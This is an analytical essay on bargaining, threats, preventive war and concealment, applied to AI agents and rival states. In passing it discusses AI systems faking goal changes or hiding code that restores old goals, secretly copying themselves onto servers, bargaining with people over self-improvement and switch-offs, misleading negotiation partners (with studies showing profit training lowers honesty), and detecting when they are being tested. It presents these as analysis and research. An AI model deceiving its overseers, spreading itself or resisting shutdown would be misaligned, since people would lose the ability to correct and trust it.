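An AI system might change its goals without its owner telling it to. Miller and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence could have reason to change its utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, to resist blackmail. If it came to value never giving in, and potential blackmailers could see this, they would probably leave it alone.

This seems to conflict with a common argument that an intelligent agent will protect its goals. An agent that wants paperclips would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, and an agent that stops wanting paperclips will usually make fewer. Miller and colleagues reply that other agents respond to the goal itself as well as to the actions it leads to. A paperclip maker that hates giving in to blackmail may end up with more paperclips because nobody threatens to destroy them. They give three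 conditions that would probably hold in most such cases:

- The agent expects the change to leave it better off by its old measure.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The third condition makes modelling essential. An agent gains from changing its goals only if others can read it, and it may gain a lot if they can do so easily. It would gain even more by faking the change, so others will look for evidence that is hard to forge. They may suspect it of hiding code that will later restore its old goals. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many such agents to choose goals that others can easily verify.

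An agent could also use this ability to become a better blackmailer, by giving itself a visible desire to carry out its threats.

Resisting threats may be most valuable when they are very unlikely to be real. Suppose someone claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy an astronomical number of paperclips unless the agent hands over a small sum. An agent that multiplies the harm by its probability may pay even if it puts the chance at one in a trillion. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could stop caring about such remote possibilities when someone uses them to threaten it, or come to value revenge on anyone who makes such a threat.

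More strangely, an agent could profit from its enemies. A paperclip maker that expects hostile agents could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, producing the paperclips it originally wanted. Baumann proposes a similar version of surrogate goals, in which carrying out a threat would produce something good, but considers it particularly fragile.

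One objection to all these changes is that they may not last. An agent that has come to care about platinum spheres would have reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to stop caring about them so that nobody could use them against it. Baumann attributes this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had independently considered a similar idea. Baumann answers that the agent could also make itself value keeping its new goals. Alternatively, it could leave its goals alone and follow whatever policy would have been best to adopt in advance, including taking threats against the surrogate seriously.

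### Why some researchers rank threats among the gravest risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected future suffering, and it is especially concerned about threats against altruistic values. A threatener looks for what its target minds most, so if the target cares about preventing suffering, the most effective threat may be to cause it. This could give even an AI system that is indifferent to people a reason to make them suffer. Baumann adds that if an AI system has learned human preferences, a rival might threaten the worst violations of them, such as killing people. An extortioner may therefore have more to gain from harming people if the AI system that protects them represents humane values more faithfully.

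The group points to the Cold War as evidence that strategic threats can endanger civilisation, and expects advanced AI to increase the harm such threats could do. It also doubts that intelligence alone will prevent conflict, because private information could leave two agents disagreeing about whether a threat is credible, and the agent making the threat might then carry it out. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make some commitments that humans can't, which could make both threats and promises more believable.

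The Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that few others work on the problem, and that preventing the worst conflicts may be easier than making AI systems behave well in every respect. It acknowledges that the second claim may not hold if AI systems have already escaped human control, because limiting the damage could then be harder than preventing the loss of control. It adds that smarter successors may not solve the problem, because early systems will have to bargain over how to design them and may lock in bad habits.

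How much priority threats deserve depends partly on ethics. DiGiovanni accepts in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that the worst outcomes of this kind seem much less likely than human extinction. People who consider preventing suffering far more urgent than anything else may still put them first. One commenter on the group's agenda agreed that conflict and threats are the most plausible routes to widespread deliberate suffering, but thought that on most other ethical views, work on AI systems that don't care about people would do more good. Another commenter replied that suffering could reach an enormous scale without any threats, for instance if a vast civilisation spent even 0.01% of its resources on simulations containing suffering creatures.

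Even within the group, the concern doesn't depend on believing that conflict is likely. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

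## Theory: foreseen shifts of power and preventive attack

An agent that expects to grow weaker may attack without demanding anything, to settle a dispute while it can still win. Such a preventive attack doesn't require bluffing, mistakes or hidden information. In Fearon's model, the two sides agree about how strong each is now and will be later, and this agreement is part of why they fight.

### A fight that both sides see coming

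Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 next year. A would win a fight today with probability 0.8. Both know that B is growing stronger and that A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 next year. A fight reduces each side's total by 0.1, and whoever wins a fight today takes both prizes.

Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Since the prizes are worth 2 in total, both would do better with any deal that gave A between 1.5 and 1.7. B can give A all of today's prize. But next year B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it will leave A no more than 0.3 of that year's prize. A can therefore expect at most 1.3 from peace, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from fighting today, so it attacks.

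B would promise A 0.6 of next year's prize to prevent this, but A wouldn't believe the promise because B would do better by breaking it next year.

Now suppose A doesn't foresee its decline. B offers 0.8 of today's prize, and A accepts because it expects the same next year, for a total of 1.6. A year later, A finds it is weak and settles for at most 0.3.

| | A gets | B gets | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
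| A doesn't foresee its decline and settles | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A foresees its decline and attacks | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B can bind itself to give A 0.6 next year | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The accurate forecast causes the fight. It is worth 0.4 to A, but it costs B 0.6.

A forecast can also prevent a fight if A would otherwise have thought B's growth likely enough to attack. Suppose neither side knows whether B will grow. A can get up to 0.9 next year if B doesn't grow and up to 0.3 if it does. At even odds, A can expect up to 0.6 next year on top of today's prize, so B can offer A enough to prevent an attack. A reliable public forecast would then lead to a fight half the time, when it shows that B will grow. But if A started out 80% sure that B would grow, it would attack without a forecast, and the forecast would prevent one attack in five. A forecast therefore makes a fight more likely if A initially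 puts the chance of growth below two-thirds, and less likely if A puts it above.

To attack, A must also care enough about next year. If it counted the second prize at half its value, fighting would be worth 1.1 and peace up to 1.15, so it would settle. In all these cases, A fears the bargain it will have to accept once B is strong. Fearon points out that this differs from the usual account of preventive war, in which the declining side fears a later attack by its rival.

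### How large the shift must be

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Peace fails if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than a fight today would destroy. In the example, B can secure 0.3 today and 0.7 next year, an increase of 0.4, which exceeds the 0.2 a fight would destroy. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B could secure 0.5 next year, an increase of exactly 0.2. B could then give A just enough to prevent an attack, with 1 today and 0.5 next year.

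B therefore has a reason to limit its own growth. Stopping at that point would leave it with 0.5, which is better than the 0.3 it gets if A attacks. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic custom of "compensation" in the same way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack.

Powell shows that two other causes of war work in the same way. One is the advantage of striking first. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but 0.45 if B did, and each would again lose 0.1 by fighting. For a single prize worth 1, A would need at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking and B would need at least 0.45. Together they would need 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth. An agent that keeps talking shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking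 first has often caused wars alone. He writes that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first didn't reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks the advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

The other cause is a concession that strengthens whoever receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was fear that he would use them to press for more. Fearon proved that two sides can avoid war over such territory if they can transfer it in steps too small to change the balance of power much. In Powell's version, fighting destroys a fixed share of what is at stake, and war is certain only if a concession greatly raises the recipient's chance of winning. If that share is a fifth, the increase must be at least 25 percentage points.

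Powell also describes a separate reason for fully informed sides to fight. If each side must keep spending on defence to deter the other, one may decide that a single war to remove the threat would cost less. Both would prefer to disarm together, so better ways of checking that a rival had disarmed could help.

### When learning more makes peace less likely

Models of private information usually assume that the two sides would settle if they knew everything about each other. Powell argues that this gives a strange account of some wars. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. Powell argues that Britain grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and that war became more likely as it learned. The usual account would instead attribute the war to remaining uncertainty about how much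 would satisfy Hitler. Powell acknowledges that Germany's doubts about British resolve may also have contributed, but finds them a poor explanation for Germany's all-out offensive plans in the summer of 1940.

Long civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance alone. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years the fighters usually understand each other's abilities, tactics and resolve quite well. If ignorance were all that kept them fighting, they should have settled by then.

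Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, combine private information with shifting power in one model. When private information is the only problem, fighting reveals how strong each side is and so helps them settle. When power is also shifting, fighting may reveal that the opponent will become unacceptably strong, which gives a side reason to keep fighting. Wars in this model can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last. A side's aims also grow as it becomes surer of its opponent's future strength. The same logic applies in the earlier example, where A would accept a deal while it thought B's growth less than two-thirds likely, but would refuse any deal B could offer once the evidence raised its estimate above two-thirds.

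So far, A and B have both known that they want the same prize, but a declining agent may be unsure whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. Some scholars argue that this doubt makes preventive war hard to avoid, because a hostile rival can act friendly until it is strong. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, shows that war can be avoided in a model where the declining side can contain its rival to a limited degree without fighting. A hostile rival acts friendly to be left alone while it grows, so partial containment reduces what it gains from pretending and makes continued cooperation better evidence of good intentions. In Yoder's model, this evidence is enough to prevent war between sides with compatible goals, even when the power shift is large. Rational preventive war then happens only when the declining side knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own.

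Knowledge of a rival's future strength and knowledge of its values can therefore have opposite effects on an agent's incentive to attack. An agent that learns only that a rival will soon overtake it has a new reason to attack. If it also learns that the rival wants nothing it has, that reason disappears. But proof that their goals conflict would remove the doubt that had kept it from attacking. Containment also uses resources, and in Yoder's model even states with compatible goals devote some to it when power is shifting.

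### When a rival chooses to grow

In the two-period example, B grows stronger whatever it chooses. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons. A rival that can see this decision can deter it.

Their basic model has two periods and the following steps, with numbers added here for illustration:

1. B decides whether to arm, which costs it 0.1. The weapons will not be ready until the second period.
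2. If B arms, A detects it with some probability. A never gets a false alarm.
3. A either attacks or offers B a settlement. An attack destroys 0.2 and stops the weapons from being finished.
4. If B has armed and A hasn't attacked, B can secure 0.5 more in the second period than it otherwise could.

If A always detects arming, it will attack an armed B, because losing 0.2 now is better than losing 0.5 later. B knows this, so it doesn't waste 0.1 on arming, and there is no war. Peace also holds if arming would lose B more than it gains, or if the shift in power is too small to be worth a war, in which case B may arm and A tolerates it.

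When A often fails to detect arming, neither side has a safe course. If A never attacked without evidence, B would arm. If B always armed, A would always attack, and B would have wasted its money. In equilibrium, B arms some of the time, and A sometimes attacks on suspicion alone. The formulas that Debs and Monteiro derive give these results for the numbers above:

| Chance that A detects arming | How often B arms | How often A attacks | Share of attacks on a B that wasn't arming |
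|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 57% | 71% | 36% |
| 79% | 76% | 62% | 2% |
| 80% or more | Never | Never | – |

Better detection makes attacks rarer and much less often mistaken. Most of the benefit comes at the 80% threshold. Just below it, A hardly ever attacks without evidence, which encourages B to arm, and A usually catches B. Attacks are so frequent partly because A's offers leave B with no more than it would get from a war, so B risks only the 0.1 it spends on arming. An agent with more to lose from an attack would be easier to deter.

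Repeating the game doesn't guarantee peace, even between very patient sides. A could make concessions to B in return for B not arming, but it would have to keep making them. A preventive war would remove B's weapons programme for a time without any concessions, so the concessions needed for peace can make war more attractive.

Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The political scientist David Lake, whose own account of the war they challenge, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He agrees with much of their argument but thinks it leaves out what mattered most. In the model, an unarmed target fails to prove its innocence because a negative is hard to prove. Lake answers that Saddam Hussein didn't try, because he also wanted Iran and possible rebels at home to fear his weapons. Lake also doubts that American leaders were uncertain. He says nearly all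 of them were convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons, and compares this to having full information, "even if that information was wrong". He adds that they ignored what it would take to govern Iraq afterwards, and so badly misjudged how costly and effective the war would be.

Lake's second point is mainly a criticism of the model, which assumes that A knows how good its evidence is. An agent that is confident in a false picture of its rival behaves like one that has caught the rival arming, and it will attack even if the rival has done nothing. A more accurate picture would have removed the reason to attack, whereas in the two-period example accuracy created it.

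### Do AI systems grow or arm?

For AI systems, power can shift in either way. If a company replaces its agent with a much stronger model, the agent hasn't chosen to grow stronger, so a rival agent can't deter it. An agent that secretly copies itself onto more servers, or collects ways to break into a rival's systems, is arming. The company that trains a new model is also making a choice, and outsiders can sometimes detect the data centres and electricity use that a large training run requires. A better algorithm, or a better way to use an existing model, is far easier to hide.

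In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts of power between AI systems and people. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain an ability suddenly as they are scaled up, and they may increasingly improve themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. Humanity would then be the declining side and could not trust an AI system to keep a bargain made today once the system was stronger. Faster shifts make this worse because they leave the declining side less time to find allies, catch up or reach an accommodation.

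The evidence for sudden gains is weaker than the evidence for steady ones. Goldstein relies on 2022 research by Jason Wei and colleagues, in which models abruptly began to succeed on some tests as they got larger. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying improvement is smooth. A smooth gain in skill could still shift power abruptly if, for example, a system became just good enough to break a rival's defences.

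Two AI systems wouldn't necessarily face the same shift in power as an AI system and humanity. If both improved at the same pace, their relative strength might hardly change. The danger would come from a difference in pace, and self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. Each system might also forecast the other's progress better than people could. This would help each notice if the other was arming, but the slower one could also conclude that it had only a short time left to act.

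Some bargains would shift power, such as Goldstein's examples of bargaining over whether an AI system may improve itself and whether people may switch it off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because permission to improve a little is permission to gain a little power. Fearon's later argument implies that small steps may be safer than Goldstein suggests, if no step brings a sudden jump in power and each side can check where the other has stopped. An off-switch is harder to divide into steps than self-improvement is.

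Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and capping how fast they increase. A cap works like B's decision to limit its growth in the example. The weaker side would need reliable measurements to know that growth was staying within the cap. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions.

Most commercial agents today have a simpler remedy, which is a contract. A supplier's agent that expects its rival to have a stronger model next year can ask for a two-year contract now, and a court will enforce it. Preventive conflict is a greater risk where no court has authority over both sides, or where one side expects to become strong enough to ignore the court's rulings.

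### Binding a stronger successor

Without a court, B would have to bind its future self. A needs at least 0.5 of next year's prize, and next year's B will want to leave A no more than 0.3. If B is an AI system, next year's B may be a different model with different goals. A might inspect today's B completely and still learn little about a successor that nobody has trained yet.

The treaty-keeping successor that Clifton and colleagues describe would solve this if A and B built it together and gave it control of the prize. It would be less reassuring if B built it alone, or if B's developer could retrain it later. A successor much more capable than B may also find ways around restraints that A and B designed and thought secure.

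An agent that is compensated in advance doesn't have to trust a successor. In the example, B can't give A enough in advance because today's prize is worth only 1. If B could also hand over some other asset worth slightly more than 0.2, A would have no reason to attack, and B would still end up with almost 0.5 instead of 0.3. B could also give the asset to a third party that would release it to A if B broke the deal. This works only if B can't seize the asset back once B has grown stronger.

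A declining agent that does not care what happens after its replacement has nothing to gain from a preventive attack. An AI system that its developer will retire next month might be such an agent. But its owner may care about later outcomes, and a faithful agent would then share the owner's reason to attack.

### States that compete over AI

States might also go to war to stop a rival from building advanced AI, without any AI system choosing to fight. The online post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to this case and argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead is in A's position, and the rival can't credibly promise to share the benefits.

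*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe the major powers are already in this position. They want states to make it more stable by being clear about how they would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities.

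In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the proposal treats AI development as arming that other states can see. It should work if states can detect a dangerous project in time and stop it without unacceptable losses. Jason Ross Arnold disputes the first condition in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that a state watching chips and data centres may miss an advance in algorithms or mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that states would need to set the threshold for intervening before AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, because by then rivals may be unable to detect the improvement or respond in time. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends the proposal as better than its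 alternatives.

How well sabotage works also matters. If it delays a project by only a few months, a state may decide that it isn't worth repeating, and its rival will go on building. If it is effective and destroys little, states have more reason to use it on suspicion. In the numerical version of Debs and Monteiro's model, with a 50% chance of detection, B arms 57% of the time when an attack destroys 0.2 and 33% of the time when it destroys 0.1. Attacks also become slightly rarer, but the share of attacks that hit a B that wasn't arming rises from 36% to 60%.

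## Theory: why an agent would keep itself hard to model

If rivals can observe an agent, they have less reason to attack it on suspicion, but they can also see how much to demand from it. Weak agents have the most reason to stay hard to model. In the bargain where 30% of Bs are weak, A can't tell which ones, so it makes the safe demand of 0.65 instead of 0.90. This gives a weak B an information rent of 0.25, and it would give up as much as that to keep A from finding out that it is weak.

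### Who pays for a disguise

In this case A is worse off, getting 0.65 on average instead of the 0.725 it would get if it could read every B. Nobody fights, so the only waste is whatever resources weak Bs use to hide.

Hiding does more damage when half of all Bs are weak. Suppose A can recognise a weak B unless that B spends 0.05 on a disguise that makes it look tough. The disguise is well worth buying if no other weak B has one, because A then trusts appearances, but it is wasted if every weak B has one, because A then demands 0.90 from everyone. In equilibrium, 60% of weak Bs buy one, and A demands 0.90 from 80% of the Bs that look tough. Two in five encounters then end in a fight, compared with none if disguises were impossible. Fights become more common as disguises get cheaper, and at a price of 0.01 nearly half of all encounters end in one.

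Weak Bs gain nothing on average, because A's tougher demands cancel the benefit of the disguise. A's average payoff falls from 0.775 to 0.70. Tough Bs avoid a loss only because A never offers them more than they would get by fighting. If A shared the gains from peace equally with any B it knew to be tough, that B would get 0.425, and it would lose 0.075 when A took it for a weak B in disguise.

### When silence gives weakness away

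A common objection is that hiding doesn't work, because agents with good news will reveal it and everyone will assume the worst about those who stay silent. Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose a used electric car is worth $6,000, $8,000 or $10,000, depending on its battery. The three kinds are equally common, and every seller has a test report that nobody can fake. If no seller showed the report, buyers would pay $8,000, the average value. Sellers of $10,000 cars would get a higher price by showing it. Buyers would then pay only $7,000 for a car whose seller didn't show a report, so sellers of $8,000 cars would show theirs too. Any car whose report was still hidden would have to be worth $6,000. Economists call this unravelling.

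If tough Bs gained even slightly by proving that they were tough, they would do so, and the Bs that offered no proof would be exposed as weak. In the basic bargain, tough Bs gain nothing by proving it, so this unravelling never starts.

Unravelling can also stop partway. If showing a report cost $1,500, sellers of the best cars would still pay, but sellers of $8,000 cars would rather keep quiet and accept $7,000. Buyers also learn less from a seller's silence if some sellers have never tested their batteries. And an agent may keep quiet about a strength because proving it would reveal something else. For example, an inspection that shows B is tough might also expose its weak spot.

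An agent with two enemies may have good reason to hide whether it is strong or weak. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack pre-emptively if the country were growing strong. Under some conditions, the country does best by keeping both adversaries uncertain about its strength.

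### Secrets, random moves and unheard threats

Strong and honest agents can also need secrets. In the password game, the project collapsed because one player could read the other's password, even though the player who chose the password had done nothing wrong.

Some agents need to hide only their next move. A firm that can check just one of its two servers for intruders each night should choose at random, because an intruder that could predict the choice would always attack the other server. Random checks catch an intruder half the time. The firm can publish this policy without weakening it, as long as it keeps each night's choice secret.

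Unpredictability can also discourage a rival from arming. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, considers a state that can answer a rival's growing power with war or with limited strikes. The rival doesn't know how good the state is at limited strikes, so it doesn't know how far it can arm before the state prefers war. Suppose a small weapons programme is safe and worth 0.1 to the rival, while a large one is worth 0.3 if the state responds with a limited strike and −0.5 if it responds with war. The rival chooses the small programme if it puts the chance of war above 25%. If the state then demonstrates new precision weapons, the rival may expect limited strikes rather than war, lower its estimate of the chance of war to 10%, and choose the large programme. Schram concludes that a state may rationally turn down a free improvement in its ability to carry out limited strikes.

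Schelling pointed out that a threat can't influence someone who can't receive or understand it. If an attacker knows that a firm's system deletes all threatening messages unread, it gains nothing by sending one. This protects the firm only if the attacker can easily learn about the system. An attacker that doesn't know may send a threat, get no reply and carry it out, which in the earlier example destroys 11. A system that deletes threats may also delete genuine warnings.

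### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms inspections that reassure a rival may also help it plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this problem to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money. They argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could let in as many inspectors as its rival wanted. In their model, if inspections affected only the chance of catching a cheat, some deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was.

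Real inspections also reveal where bases are vulnerable and how well the rest of the army is equipped. They must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the deal.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and B could expect 0.45 by expelling the inspectors and arming. B will then reject any deal that gives A more than 0.55. Without inspections, attacking is worth 0.4 to A. If inspections thorough enough to deter cheating raise the value of attacking to 0.5, both sides will accept a deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.55. If they raise it to 0.6, no deal satisfies both sides, and less thorough inspections wouldn't stop B from cheating.

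Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars, when the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed them, and Britain objected to inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. Coe and Vaynman see the same problem in Iraq's resistance to weapons inspectors before 2003.

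The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to limit what inspections revealed under their 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials later decided that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The negotiators then proposed inspecting only one production facility, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

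A third party could replace the sensor by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt whether the third party is impartial.

### Ambiguity instead of weapons

A country without advanced weapons may be safer if its rivals can't be sure it has none. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that this doubt can substitute for weapons. In its model, country B decides whether to start a weapons programme and later whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Its rival, A, may be a dove that doesn't want to attack, a hawk that attacks regardless, or an opportunist that attacks unless it thinks B is likely enough to be armed.

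If opportunists could always find out whether B was armed, they would all attack when it was unarmed, so B would try to arm. If B refuses inspections, some opportunists hold back in case it is armed, so B has less need of weapons.

An armed B can have reason to refuse even perfect inspectors. A also fears a rare type of B that would share its weapons with terrorists. If A would take openness as a sign of this type, even a harmless B keeps its weapons secret, and unravelling fails.

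The table applies Baliga and Sjöström's formulas to an example in which A is a dove with probability 40%, an opportunist with probability 50% and a hawk with probability 10%. Most opportunists are only slightly tempted to attack. B loses 1 if it is attacked while unarmed and 0.5 if it is attacked while armed. Half of all weapons programmes succeed. B's average loss includes what it spends on weapons.

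| Cost of a weapons programme | Does A know whether B is armed? | How often B tries to arm | How often A attacks | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Yes | Always | 35% | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | No | 28% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.12 | Yes | Always | 35% | 0.445 |
| 0.12 | No | 10% | 48% | 0.480 |

When weapons are cheap, ambiguity reduces both arming and attacks. When they are more expensive, B seldom tries to arm. A knows this, so more opportunists risk attacking. Ambiguity then leads to fewer weapons but more conflict, and B would be better off if A knew the truth. A prefers ambiguity at both prices, because ambiguity makes it much less likely to face an armed opponent.

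Baliga and Sjöström also find that A's demand for inspections can itself encourage B to arm. Doves and hawks have no use for what inspectors find, so in some cases only opportunists demand inspections. B then knows that it faces an opportunist, and that it will be safe only if the inspectors find weapons.

### Agents that negotiate to collect data

When an agent bargains repeatedly, what it reveals in one negotiation can be used against it in the next. *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (Buron, Ductor and Guessoum, 2018) describes "curious" agents, which negotiate partly or entirely to learn how others bargain. A curious agent can pretend to want a deal, draw out a long series of offers to collect data, and then leave without agreeing. Secretive agents, which try to protect their information, respond by ending negotiations sooner, so some worthwhile sales fall through.

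Buron and colleagues propose three changes to ordinary bargaining:

1. A trusted third party collects each side's price limit and lets them negotiate only if a deal is possible.
2. The number of offers is limited, and the third party passes on both sides' offers at the same time, so that neither gains by making the last one.
3. If they don't agree, the sale goes ahead on the worst terms for both. A buyer who declared a limit of $100 pays $100, a seller who declared a limit of $60 receives $60, and the other $40 goes to the community.

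The third rule means a curious agent can't collect data without buying or selling something. In simulations, the three changes together reduced curious agents' payoffs by about a sixth and quadrupled those of ordinary agents, which cared only about price. Secretive agents went from an average loss to a gain. Limiting the number of offers didn't work well alone, because more negotiations failed and curious agents did about 10% better against secretive ones.

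The protocol still has a loophole. A buyer who would pay $100 can declare a limit of $70, so that the third party matches it only with sellers who would accept $70 or less. This guarantees the buyer a profit, even if the sale is forced. But the buyer misses every seller whose minimum price is between $70 and $100, so some trades are lost again.

### How much AI agents gain by hiding

An AI agent has little reason to hide from counterparts that can't exploit what they learn. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents information about their partners' preferences. The agents modelled those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals.

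Agents do misstate their limits, though. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language-model agents haggle over groceries. In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range in which its partner's might fall. Another language model, which could see both limits, rated the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 1 means misleading but technically true. The informed agents got only 28–42% of the gains from trade, even though they should have had a large advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents conceded too much to their partners' ambitious offers.

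Training for profit made agents better at bargaining and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it only for its own gains. When they trained it as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, the price fell by about 45% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35. When they trained it as a seller, its honesty rating fell by up to 0.72. When they trained the same model to play both sides, it made fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the available gains. They trained only one model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models may respond differently.

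Developers also tell agents to conceal things. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, instructs the buyer never to reveal its limit.

Some concealment can benefit everyone. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all played by the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved about 94% of the possible gains when agents knew only how the others' values and costs ranked, but 64% when they saw the exact figures, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. But when two agents traded ten kinds of goods, knowing the exact values helped nine of the ten models tested, because good trades were harder to find without that information.

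### Pressure towards opaque designs

If agents become better at exploiting what they learn, competition may push developers towards opaque designs. An owner whose agent is readable would lose up to 0.25 in each bargain where the agent is weak. Unravelling favours openness, because developers of strong agents will want to prove their strength. They are more likely to do so if they can prove one fact without revealing others.

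Opaque designs could also be hard to abandon. Suppose all owners would benefit if their agents could read each other well enough to make conditional deals. If only one owner switches to a readable agent, that owner exposes its own limits but still can't make such deals, because the other agents remain opaque. Baliga and Sjöström's model likewise has one equilibrium with full disclosure and another with full ambiguity, so two sides can stay in one even when both would prefer the other.

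When an agent is hard to model, much of the harm might fall on the people who oversee it. An owner can hide an agent's price limit from rivals and still show it to an auditor. But if an agent is hard to model because nobody can interpret its workings, the auditor can't understand it either. An agent that learns to mislead counterparts for profit might also mislead its owner.

Inspecting an AI agent could be especially risky for the agent's owner. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous where what they check sits beside other secrets. In a neural network, the same parameters may determine whether an agent will keep a promise, what price it would accept and how an attacker could break into it. A test like the missile sensor would reveal only one fact, such as whether the agent has committed itself to attacking anyone who refuses its demands. It would also have to work on an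 agent that can tell when someone is testing it.

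## Laboratory experiments with people who bargain

In an experiment, researchers can decide what each bargainer knows about the other and then count how often they fail to agree. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to find out what the two sides knew. The bargainers in these experiments are usually students playing for small sums, and unlike the agents in the models above, they make mistakes and care about fairness.

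### Knowing the other player's prize

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separated the effect of what bargainers know from the effect of whether it is common knowledge. Two players bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they couldn't agree, neither won anything. Both players knew their own prize. Roth and Murnighan varied whether both, one or neither also knew the other's prize, and whether it was common knowledge who knew what.

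Any split that gave both players some tickets was better for both than no deal, and they could see this without knowing each other's prizes. But knowing both prizes gave them a new reason to disagree about which split was fair. Players who know only their own prize have little reason to propose anything except 50 tickets each, which is worth $10 on average to one player and $2.50 to the other. Someone who knows both prizes may think it fairer for the $5 player to take 80 tickets, which makes each share worth $4 on average.

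Deals moved towards this second split mainly when the $5 player knew both prizes. Disagreements were more common when it wasn't common knowledge who knew what, probably because a $20 player who hears a demand for 80 tickets, and doesn't know that the other player has seen both prizes, may mistake an appeal to fairness for greed. So common knowledge helped the players agree, while knowing the other's prize mainly changed the terms. But the experiment is a weak test of Fearon's theory, because the size of the prizes didn't affect whether a player should prefer a deal to nothing.

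### Strikes over a sum that only one side knows

Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, came closer to testing it. Two players bargained over how to split a sum of money. One knew the size of the sum, while the other knew only how likely each possible size was. The researchers called a failure to agree a strike.

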